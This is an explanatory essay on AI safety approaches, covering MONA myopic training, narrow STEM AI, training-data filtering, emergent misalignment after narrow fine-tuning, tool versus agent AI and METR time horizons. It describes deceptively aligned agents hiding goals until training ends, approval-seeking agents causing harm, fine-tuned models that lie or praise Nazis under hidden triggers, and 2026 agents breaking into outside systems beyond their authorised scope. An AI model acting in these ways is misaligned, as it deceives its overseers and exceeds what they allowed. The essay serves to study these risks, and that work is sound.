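Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually scores a chat model's single response, with no credit for what happens later in the conversation, and Lindner described this as more or less MONA already. The difference between MONA and ordinary multi-step training matters more as developers train agents on longer tasks. When a reader of the blog post asked why companies weren't using MONA for computer-using agents, a co-author answered that MONA often lowers the measured reward and that serious reward hacking was still uncommon. The team had wanted to test more realistic tasks but couldn't get ordinary multi-step training to work well enough on language models at the time. By June 2025 Lindner thought such tests would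 be much easier, but the core team had moved on to other projects.

### Whether an agent that seeks approval is intent-aligned

If MONA works as planned, the agent tries to get a high reward and approval for its next step. This aim differs from doing what its operator wants, even if the two usually lead to the same actions. The agent is therefore not intent-aligned and belongs with the myopic agents in Hubinger's list.

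The difference matters when the overseer is wrong. Suppose an overseer thinks deleting a folder will help a project, but the agent knows the folder contains the only copy of the results. An intent-aligned agent would warn the overseer, because the overseer wants the project to succeed. An agent that wants only approval would delete the folder unless it expected a warning to earn more approval. Overseers can encourage warnings by rewarding them, but then the agent will give whatever warnings the overseer finds convincing.

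Seeking approval one step at a time helps when the agent's aims are slightly wrong. An agent that misunderstands what its operator wants, and cares about the long-term result, may spend many steps working towards the wrong outcome and may have a reason to stop people from correcting it. A truly myopic agent has no such reason, because the correction would affect only later steps. It can go wrong only through what it does, or persuades the overseer to accept, within one step.

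Developers who rely on MONA therefore have to show that overseers can judge individual steps, that no single step can do unacceptable harm, and that the trained agent is indifferent to later steps. They don't have to show that the agent has the right motives. MONA provides little evidence that the agent is indifferent to later steps. Lindner agreed with Filan that the method mainly addresses outer alignment.

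An agent could have long-term goals despite its training, perhaps because it began as a language model that already had them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might reason about its situation and choose a step that commits its future selves to those goals. Reinforcement learning would not reward this aim, but it would not correct it either if the step looked good to the overseer.

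One gridworld experiment started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to push in a single box instead. This shows that MONA can remove a hack that an agent already uses, as well as make new ones less likely. But this agent blocked the camera openly during training, so MONA could favour other moves. A deceptively aligned agent would take only approved steps until training ended, so MONA would have nothing to correct.

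Training could also produce an intent-aligned agent, one that cares about the overseer's projects for their own sake, because it would often choose the same steps as an agent that wants approval. The two agents' training records might look the same. To tell them apart, developers could set up a test like the deleted folder case, in which the agent has information that the overseer lacks and the harmful step earns more approval, and see whether the agent takes that step. An agent that gave up approval to protect the project would be showing that it cares about something beyond its next reward. That would be good if it cared about what the operator wanted, but the agent would no longer be myopic, so the safety argument for MONA would no longer apply to it.

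## Narrow task agents: STEM AI and specialist systems

MONA trains an agent to look only a limited distance ahead. Developers could instead limit what an agent knows about. A system that designs excellent catalysts but has never learned that people exist could hardly plan to deceive them. In his list of goal types, Hubinger calls such a system a narrow agent. His example is STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) AI.

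### Keeping people out of the model

In Hubinger's 2020 version, developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to check that it isn't thinking about anything outside this "sandbox".

The argument for safety is that a system with no concept of people can't deliberately deceive them. To deceive an engineer, a system has to represent her, predict what she will believe after reading a design, and choose a design that leads her to believe something false. Manipulation requires more, such as information about what she wants and what would persuade her. Hubinger adds that modelling an agent makes a model more likely to become one, so leaving people out should also make it easier to keep the model from optimising.

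Hubinger doesn't think the training objective is safe in itself. Suppose a theorem prover had the goal of proving as many theorems as possible. More computers would help, and people who might switch it off would be an obstacle. He expects that, in the limit, the best STEM AIs would have goals of this kind and come into conflict with people. The hope is that a real system won't reach that conflict, because it hasn't learned that there are other computers to take or people who might stop it.

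The sandbox could also fail because a model that thinks only about science could still create a second model that thinks about other things. For example, it might search for a program that predicts the results of experiments, and the best program might also predict the laboratory staff. Hubinger suggests that developers could either try to prevent all inner optimisers, as in microscope AI, or make sure that any inner optimiser is myopic, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee either.

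Later critics who tried to write STEM AI out as a training story complained that its goal is underspecified. "A model that solves scientific problems and thinks about nothing else" describes what the model thinks about but not how it works, much like "a model that classifies cats well". A set of heuristics, a predictor of experimental results and an agent whose goal is to obtain proofs would all fit. The critics accept that restricting the subject matter pushes training away from models that learn about agents they could deceive, but they think this effect is weak and won't be enough alone.

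Restricting training to STEM also offers limited protection, because computer science is a STEM subject. A system trained on operating systems and network protocols may know a lot about machines like the one it runs on, and breaking into a computer can require very little knowledge of its owner. A developer who relies on the system's ignorance for safety would have to exclude this material as well as psychology.

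### AlphaFold as a working specialist

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a useful system with no knowledge of people. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes a version that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

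The user enters the sequence as a string of letters. The program looks up related sequences from other species and any known structures of similar proteins. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one has to fit a change at the other. The neural network uses these clues to estimate how each pair of amino acids is arranged, then places the atoms in space. It outputs their coordinates and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each part of the chain. In a blind test in 2020, the median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

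AlphaFold has no incentive to model its users. Its input doesn't include who submitted the sequence, and training scored its predictions mainly against laboratory-measured structures. Knowing whether the user was a student or a drug company would not make a prediction more accurate. Publishing a prediction also doesn't change how the protein folds, so there is no incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions, which distorts forecasts of bank failures.

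However, AlphaFold is a predictor, so its safety doesn't come from narrowness alone. AlphaZero, the chess program discussed earlier, is a better example of a narrow agent. It chooses moves for their effects and can plan far ahead, but only on the board. It would never try to distract an opponent, because its model of the game doesn't include the opponent's attention.

A chess program doesn't need knowledge of people because the rules of chess cover everything it needs to play. An agent that ran a laboratory would have to order chemicals, share equipment and find out why a technician had skipped a step. As a scientific system takes over more of the work around a prediction, learning about people becomes more useful for its task.

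### Whether science can leave people out

Protein folding and theorem proving don't require a model of people, but some scientific problems do. Suppose each person infected with a new virus infects two others. A system that models only the virus predicts that one case will lead to 1,024 new cases in the tenth generation. If people become frightened after the fifth generation and halve their contacts, each case leads to one more, and the tenth generation has 32 new cases. Predicting that drop in contact requires some understanding of fear, trust and habit.

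People could supply the predictions about human behavior themselves. An epidemiologist could tell the system that contacts will halve after five generations, and the system would calculate the rest. Many problems can be divided this way, so the claim that science needs no model of people is more plausible for particular tasks than for whole sciences. But the system is less useful if people have to make these predictions for it, and they have to make them well.

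Scientific literature is harder to handle. Papers contain exaggerations and mistakes, and a good reader considers who wrote a claim and why, as with the drug manufacturer in the Scientist AI example. A STEM AI couldn't reason this way, so it would need data it could take at face value. AlphaFold had well over 100,000 measured structures in a common format, but few other fields have a comparable dataset.

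Even clean data contains some information about people. Exam problems usually have neat answers, so a model that learns to expect neat answers has learned something about examiners. That leak is harmless, but human ratings would cause a more serious one. If people score a system's designs, training will favour designs that look convincing, including some that are wrong. Training can find these by trial and error, even if the system has no explicit concept of a person. To avoid this, a developer has to score the system using experiments, simulations or automatic proof checkers.

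Those scores have faults too. A search for drugs that do well in a simulation may find molecules that score well because of errors in the simulation. A system without knowledge of people lacks the means to deceive them deliberately, but users still have to check whether its answers are right.

Alignment research is a scientific subject that can't be studied without considering people. Hubinger points out that STEM AI, unlike every other proposal he considers, therefore couldn't help align later systems, because its safety depends on not modeling people at all. He suggests focusing it on technologies that might help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation (simulating a particular brain on a computer), though he is unsure how much this would help. Emulation also fits awkwardly with the plan to avoid modeling people, since a simulated human brain is an extremely detailed model of a person.

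### Learning a narrow skill on its own

A developer can build a specialist model by training it from scratch on narrow data or by cutting down a general model. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested both approaches in *On the creation of narrow AI*.

For the first, they invented a puzzle with four switches and 64 other bits, each 0 or 1. Each switch has its own set of four bits, which the network isn't told. When one switch is on, the network has to output whether that switch's set contains an odd or even number of 1s. When all four switches are on, it has to do the same for all 16 bits together.

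The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four small tasks and the large one. Within two billion examples, 27 of them learned the large task, typically in under 200 million. They trained another 40 on the large task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

This is probably because the small tasks are parts of the large one. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network doesn't try these one by one, but the difference gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to find all 16 bits at once. After learning the four small sets, the network only has to combine four answers.

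If science is like this puzzle, a system trained only on advanced problems may never learn to solve them. The extra tasks helped because they were components of the target task, as arithmetic is a component of physics. Developers might therefore get the same benefit by broadening the training within science, without teaching the system about people. Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a large body of text, so the result shows only that broad training is sometimes necessary.

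For the second approach, the researchers pruned general networks, deleting the parts that a chosen skill seems to need least. They tried this on small networks that had learned two complex skills. Even after they had deleted as much as they could without losing the first skill, a little more training could often recover some of the second. The skills separated more cleanly in some networks than in others. Pruning worked better when they first trained the network on the wanted skill with a penalty that pushed whole groups of connections towards zero. The unwanted skill then didn't come back at any level of pruning.

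They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, to specialise it in Python code. Pruning and then retraining used data more efficiently than training a small model from scratch or training one to copy a larger model. But after moderate retraining, deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least useful for Python, so the model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons to keep. They didn't test what else the pruned models could do, so the experiment is evidence about training efficiency but provides little evidence about whether pruning removes dangerous knowledge.

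### Filtering knowledge out of the data

Developers could also remove unwanted knowledge from the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

Their stricter filter deleted documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. A more selective version passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored the harmless ones in the final stage. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

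The researchers measured knowledge with questions on relevant but fairly harmless biology. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without comparing it with the others. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning can typically undo those safeguards within several hundred steps. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They concede that a determined attacker could use more computing power, though they think good training material would be hard to obtain.

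The protection failed when the prompt included a passage containing the missing information, because the filtered models could use it. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics, helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage together. A STEM AI would have the same weakness. Even if its training data contained nothing about people, it might learn about them from a search engine or a folder of emails.

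O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as facts about viruses, but not general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. In earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour.

Knowledge of people seems harder to filter out than the first kind. Deleting 9 per cent of documents can remove most discussion of a specialised subject, but people wrote nearly all the text on the web for other people to read, so a filter strict enough to hide knowledge of people would leave very little. STEM AI's developers would probably have to build a separate dataset from measurements, simulations and formal proofs. They would then face the problem in the switch puzzle if the system couldn't learn the simpler skills it needed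 from that data.

The experiment also used weak models. The unfiltered one scored only about 50 per cent on the standard four-choice biology test, where guessing would score 25 per cent. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the remaining data, and the experiment can't show how likely this is.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Michaud and colleagues note that developers usually make a specialist by fine-tuning a general model on one subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that such fine-tuning can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned general models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. When asked about subjects other than programming, the models sometimes praised Nazis, lied about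 facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates as 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. In a control experiment, the prompts included an explanation that the insecure code was for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the code itself couldn't be the whole cause.

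Later work found the effect in other settings. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported it after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and found slightly more of it when the errors were subtle. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code made models from four families, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5, less aligned. Tice and colleagues pre-trained models on stories of well-behaved AIs, but this didn't prevent the effect.

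The misbehaviour can also be hard to see. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When code made up 20 per cent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but the rate was 22.3 per cent when the prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, one-fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model never gave a misaligned answer when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7 per cent of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip.

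A general model that developers have narrowed to one job could pass a broad safety test and still misbehave on questions that resemble its specialist training, which are the ones people will ask it.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad behaviour can make it misaligned more broadly. According to one account, a general model has learned to represent many characters, and it learns from bad examples to treat the assistant as a bad one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that amplifying single features associated with such characters made previously aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. Before any bad fine-tuning, Nadaf measured how a 14-billion-parameter model's internal activity changed when the same text came from a reckless speaker instead of a careful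 one. Blocking that difference throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. But it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, and the result comes from only one model.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the original model's internals to measure how close each test question was to the bad training data. The closer the question, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the effect by about half on average even though the content stayed the same.

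*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found the effect brittle. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that insecure code tends to produce invasions of privacy and attempts to gain control, while wrong advice produces harmful recommendations. It leaves the cause open.

Under either account, the spread depends on what the general model had already learned. A small artificial experiment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) supports this. For tasks that were harder to learn, bad behaviour spread from one domain to others only if pre-training had included similar behaviour. A system trained narrowly from the start lacks that material. AlphaFold would predict false structures if it were trained on them, but it has no human characters to draw on and can't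 answer questions about other subjects. The fine-tuning results therefore point to a risk in narrowed general models, but they give no reason to expect the same failure in a system that was never general.

### Specialists compared with general models

Developers nonetheless have the most reason to use narrowed general models. Michaud and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best system in any domain was usually a general one. One possible explanation they offer is that a general model is a large collection of separate skills, in which case developers should eventually be able to extract the ones they want. They also suggest that its ability may come from a single method that it applies to everything, and a specialist may then never be as strong.

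Mathematics should suit STEM AI well, because a computer can check many of the answers and none of them depend on facts about people. Specialist systems led for a time. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into formal language. These systems were not pure specialists, because they contained language models. A year later, a version of the company's general model, Gemini, solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

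A system trained only on mathematics might be able to do as well as Gemini, but Gemini's result gives customers less reason to wait for one.

Biology is more favourable to specialists. Predicting a protein's structure to within the width of an atom is a different kind of task from writing text, and AlphaFold could learn it from many measurements. AlphaFold also took little compute to train by the standards of language models. It has about 93 million parameters, and its main training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. But narrow data doesn't guarantee deep knowledge, as Kendiukhov's study of single-cell models showed.

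General models cover more of biology than AlphaFold does. They can help choose a question, read the literature and plan an experiment, which AlphaFold can't do. They also don't need to match AlphaFold at predicting structures, because they can run it and use its output. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 statement by Anthropic that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training to produce biological or other weapons.

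This makes the specialist a tool for a general agent. AlphaFold itself is still as harmless as before, but the agent that decides which proteins to examine and what to do with the predictions knows a great deal about people and needs its own safety argument. STEM AI avoids that need only if people make those decisions themselves.

An AI that only solves technical problems may be enough for a developer who mainly wants the benefits of solving them. Hubinger argues that these benefits could be worth more than everything else advanced AI might do, and could include cures for major diseases. He adds that they could give a developer a large enough lead to invest heavily in aligning more general systems.

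### Dangerous designs from harmless systems

A specialist system that never deceives anyone can still design something deadly. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a program that proposed new drug molecules and normally penalised any it predicted would be toxic. For a conference on chemical weapons, the researchers changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours, and without needing any knowledge of people, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. Nobody made the molecules, and predictions of toxicity can be wrong.

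A drug-design system needs to predict toxicity to avoid it, so developers can't delete that knowledge even though it could also be used to design toxic compounds. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, as in Deep Ignorance, has a similar problem. Most users of a general assistant wouldn't notice if it lacked some virology knowledge, but a system that designs vaccines may need the dangerous material.

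A system with no information about people can be easier to misuse. A general assistant may recognise what someone is trying to do and refuse. A molecule generator receives only a set of target properties, which don't show whether the user wants to make a medicine or a poison. Its developers therefore have to control who uses it, and companies that make chemicals or DNA to order have to check what they are asked to make. Describing a system as narrow isn't enough to show that it passes the test of desirability. Two systems could have equally little information about people, but one might predict the shapes of existing proteins while the other designs new toxins.

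Even well-intentioned use of STEM AI could be harmful. Hubinger worries that it could speed up technology, including the technology for building more powerful AI, without matching progress in making that AI safe. Better chip designs, for example, would be available to developers training general agents as well as to those building only specialists.

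## From text predictors to deployed agents, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 the most capable language models only predicted text. By 2026 their developers were selling agents, built on language models, that could carry out tasks that take a skilled person hours. No law or technical obstacle forced companies to switch, so the change is evidence that agents are more competitive than text predictors. It is weaker evidence that only agents could have done these tasks, because the models' general ability also grew greatly over the same years.

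### From completing text to completing tasks

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was close to the pure predictor described in the simulator account. Its training never scored text it had written itself. To get a summary, a user had to write the start of a document in which a summary would naturally come next, and then decide what to do with the result.

These models became much easier to use through instruction tuning, which fine-tunes them on example requests and responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a 2022 OpenAI test, people preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But training now rewarded the model for its own answers, usually one at a time. A person still read each response before anyone acted on it.

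OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, added reinforcement learning on reasoning. The model wrote a long series of steps before answering, and training rewarded the series if the final answer was right. Because the model wrote the later steps itself, rather than predicting existing text, training could favour a step because of where it led. The objective was therefore no longer myopic, at least within one answer.

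Developers then gave models tools for running commands, editing files and browsing the web, and trained them on tasks that take many actions. A model's output could now take effect without a person acting on it first. Training could also reward an action for results that came much later. Using MONA would prevent this, but the model would perform somewhat worse.

Companies built agents because customers wanted them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective also tends to make them more like agents, even if nobody intends it. Reasoning training is a plausible example, since correct answers are useful even to someone who doesn't want an agent.

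### How a loop makes an agent of a predictor

The scaffold that turns a model into an agent can be very short:

```
record = instructions + task
repeat at most 30 times:
    text = model(record)
    command = find_command(text)
    if command is "submit": stop
    if permitted(command): result = run(command)
    else: result = "not permitted"
    record = record + text + result
```

Suppose the task is to fix a program that crashes on empty files. The record looks like the log of an engineer at work, so a good predictor continues it with what an engineer would do next, perhaps a command that opens the relevant file. The scaffold runs the command and adds the file's contents to the record. The model's next two entries might be a correction and then a test.

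The network still only continues a text, but the whole system chooses actions that help fix the program, which makes it an agent. The network may have no goal of its own, because the goal is written in the record.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, tested how well this works with base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They didn't change the models' parameters, but they started each record with three steps from a run by an instruction-tuned model, and gave a brief hint if the model repeated itself or submitted without editing anything. In one standard scaffold, the two best base models solved 34 and 38 per cent of the problems on an average attempt, while their post-trained versions solved 49 and 74 per cent.

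The base models could often explore and edit code, but they were bad at recovering from errors and finishing tasks. One of them, MiMo-V2.5, explicitly submitted its work in 27 per cent of runs before post-training and 89 per cent after. Qin and colleagues used different scaffolds for the base and post-trained models, so the gap is only a rough measure of what post-training adds.

They also tested their own model at several points in pre-training. Its success rate rose from 10 to 27 per cent during the stage that introduced records resembling agents' work, along with longer documents. A model can therefore learn much of an agent's behaviour by prediction alone. However, if AIs produced those records, the model is learning to predict an AI, which Hubinger and colleagues advised against.

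A plain predictor in this loop keeps some of its safety properties. Its parameters don't change while it works, so it can't learn from one run to the next unless the scaffold saves notes. People can read every command in the record. The step limit and the permission check are ordinary code, though they are only as reliable as the software that confines the commands. Scientist AI's scaffold is more restrictive, since it only releases or withholds answers. Training has also never rewarded the predictor for changing the world, unless developers have trained it on the results of the loop.

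Other properties disappear immediately. A simulated character can now do real damage, as Shanahan and colleagues warned. Myopic cognition offers little protection, because a model that considers only the next entry can still carry out a long plan if such records usually contain one. The model's output also now affects its input, since every result depends on the previous command.

### The argument that tools lose to agents

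Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could remain a tool. In his description, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best serve some purpose, but the tool explains the calculation to a user, while the agent carries out the action. His example was Google Maps, which suggests a route but has no reason to trick anyone into taking it. In the loop above, the difference is whether the code runs the command or shows it to someone.

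Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools of this kind will lose to agents for two reasons. One is that people are slow. If a person must do a fraction h of a job, measured by the time it used to take, and an AI does the rest s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s).

If h, the share of the work left to a person, is 10 per cent, an AI that works 10 times faster speeds up the job about 5 times. One that works 100 times faster speeds it up about 9 times, and no AI can speed it up 10 times. The better the AI, the more its owner gains by removing the person. People may eventually also make the results worse. Gwern gives the example of chess played by teams of humans and computers. The humans at first chose most of the moves, but later they lost games through errors as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

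Gwern's other reason is that agents should be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to try. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions.

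The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it concerns performance, not safety. An agent that could restrict itself to answering questions might not do so. The AlphaGo example is limited in a different way, because its self-play took place on a simulated board. Choosing training examples also doesn't require access to outside systems such as bank accounts. Developers could allow such actions during training and still deploy the result as a tool. The finished model may be an agent internally, as AlphaZero is, but people would decide what to do with its suggestions.

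Some critics add that most of a language model's ability comes from predicting fixed data, and that agents are a thin layer on top. Results for base models give this some support.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to treating a single goal-directed agent as the standard picture of advanced AI. His alternative is a growing collection of AI services, each delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. One service might design a circuit, another test it, and others develop new services. Together they could do anything a general agent could. At EA Global (2018), he said agents in this picture "are not central, they are products".

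Drexler's case therefore allows for agents. A coding agent that gets one task, a spending limit and a deadline is a service in his sense. He and Gwern disagree about whether customers will keep those limits when looser ones are more profitable. Gwern expects constant pressure to loosen them, though he concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents.

### What time horizons measure

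The best-known evidence of agents' progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It gives agents tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve to the results, which has roughly the form

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for a task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

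In METR's January 2026 release, GPT-4, a model from 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least 270 times GPT-4's. Its horizon at 80 per cent success was about 4 hours. If the longer horizon were exactly 16 hours, its two horizons would give b = 1, and the agent would succeed at about 94 per cent of one-hour tasks.

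Recent time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the task set contains too few tasks that the best agents fail. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Errors of that size barely affect a 270-fold increase, but they matter a great deal when comparing two recent models.

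The choice of tasks matters more. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score every task, few penalise mistakes, and none involve working with other agents. Those conditions favour a system that can keep trying until a test passes.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how AI companies use their own models. At 80 per cent success, Naam puts the horizon for real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark estimates were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. This is partly because an expert who knows a project works much faster than METR's contractors, but METR estimated that effect at about tenfold at most. If Naam is right, agents need checking far more often than the benchmark estimates suggest,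 and Gwern's argument from human slowness applies to less of the work.

### Separating ability from autonomy

METR always measures a model inside a loop, so its figures combine what the model knows with the advantage of being able to act. Elaborate scaffolds probably don't explain much of the recent improvement, although Marcus suggests in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that tools and scaffolds, rather than larger models, do. METR (2026) found no significant difference between its own scaffolds and two commercial ones, Claude Code and Codex. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that putting a different model in the same coding scaffold could change the success rate by more than 50 percentage points, while the same strong model in two different scaffolds got the same result on 93 per cent of tasks.

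But all of these scaffolds let the model act, so the comparisons can't show how well it would have done without acting. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that scaffolds had a large effect, and they note that many would look far better still against a baseline with no tools.

*Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, using models that follow written directions through simulated buildings. In one condition, the model decided when to look, move, check its progress and stop. In the others, it worked inside SmartWay or O2C-Nav, two fixed workflows that determine when to call the model and how to use its answers. *The Future is Agentic* (2025) describes this kind of difference as one of control, not structure, since a fixed pipeline can use tools and memory without choosing its own next step.

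| Model | Success when the model directs the loop | SmartWay | O2C-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 | 57% | 45% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 59% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 65% | 69% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83% | 62% | 62% |

GPT-5.5 did slightly better in the workflows, but the four strongest models did worse, by 4 to 21 points. The fixed order of steps seems to be a larger problem than SmartWay's restriction of movement to a list of suggested points, because Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 scored 84 and 81 per cent when they had to use such points but could still direct the loop. Zhou and colleagues used only 100 routes and ran most of the workflow tests once, so differences of a few points mean little. The workflows also move through the building, so the test compares more autonomy with less, not an agent with a predictor.

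*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared one long agent session with the best of many separate single attempts, a setup closer to a predictor, on 29 machine-learning tasks. With a 24-hour budget, the leading models clearly benefited from the long session. A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, won medals more often in the long session but had a better average ranking with separate attempts.

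The loop can also help with questions that require no action in the world. In *MuninAI* (2026), the small model gpt-oss-20b answered 81 of 199 research questions correctly on its own and 112 when it could search for sources in a loop. Its wrong answers fell from 87 to 13, mostly because it declined to answer more often. Access to information wasn't enough, since adding retrieved documents to the prompt without the loop made the model do worse than it did on its own.

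Autonomy doesn't always improve performance. *CypherTurn* (2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which each request becomes a database query. Thirteen did worse when working autonomously than when guided, and the other had performed close to chance when guided. The leading models' scores fell by 0.14 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A plausible explanation is that a fixed procedure works well when people already know the right steps, as they usually do for a database query but not for an unfamiliar building.

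Another way to isolate ability is to remove the written reasoning as well. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough horizon of 15 to 40 minutes for Astra when it must answer immediately. Although the tasks differ, that is several times GPT-4's horizon with a loop and tools, so the underlying model must have improved a great deal. But Astra isn't a plain predictor, and its training as an agent may have improved its immediate answers.

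These studies suggest that letting a strong model direct its own work gives it an advantage on some long tasks, and that this advantage tends to grow with the model's ability. They don't show how much of METR's 270-fold increase depended on agency. To find out, researchers would have to run the same models on METR's tasks with a person or a fixed program carrying out the models' suggestions, and account for that person's time.

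Models work less autonomously inside AI companies than they do in benchmarks. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it called that figure very uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that the models helped mainly as assistants rather than by working fully autonomously. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check these conclusions. If the conclusions are right, keeping people involved has not prevented large gains. But many of these assistants are agents working under supervision, so the gains don't show that a pure predictor could have produced them.

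Agents are also not always cheaper than people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The best agents were cheaper than people only up to a budget of about $3,300, and some agents made no real progress. The test covered one task and used models from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

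### Whether accidents or rules could favour less agentic systems

In 2026, agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, without their developers' authorisation. These incidents had commercial costs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

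OpenAI announced another pause that month. The Press Trust of India quoted the company as saying the pause included "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. On the most natural reading, people could still ask those models questions without tools. A less agentic product has an advantage while the agent is unavailable. But OpenAI said it would resume training once it had better safeguards, so it treated the pause as a delay in building agents, not as a reason to build something else.

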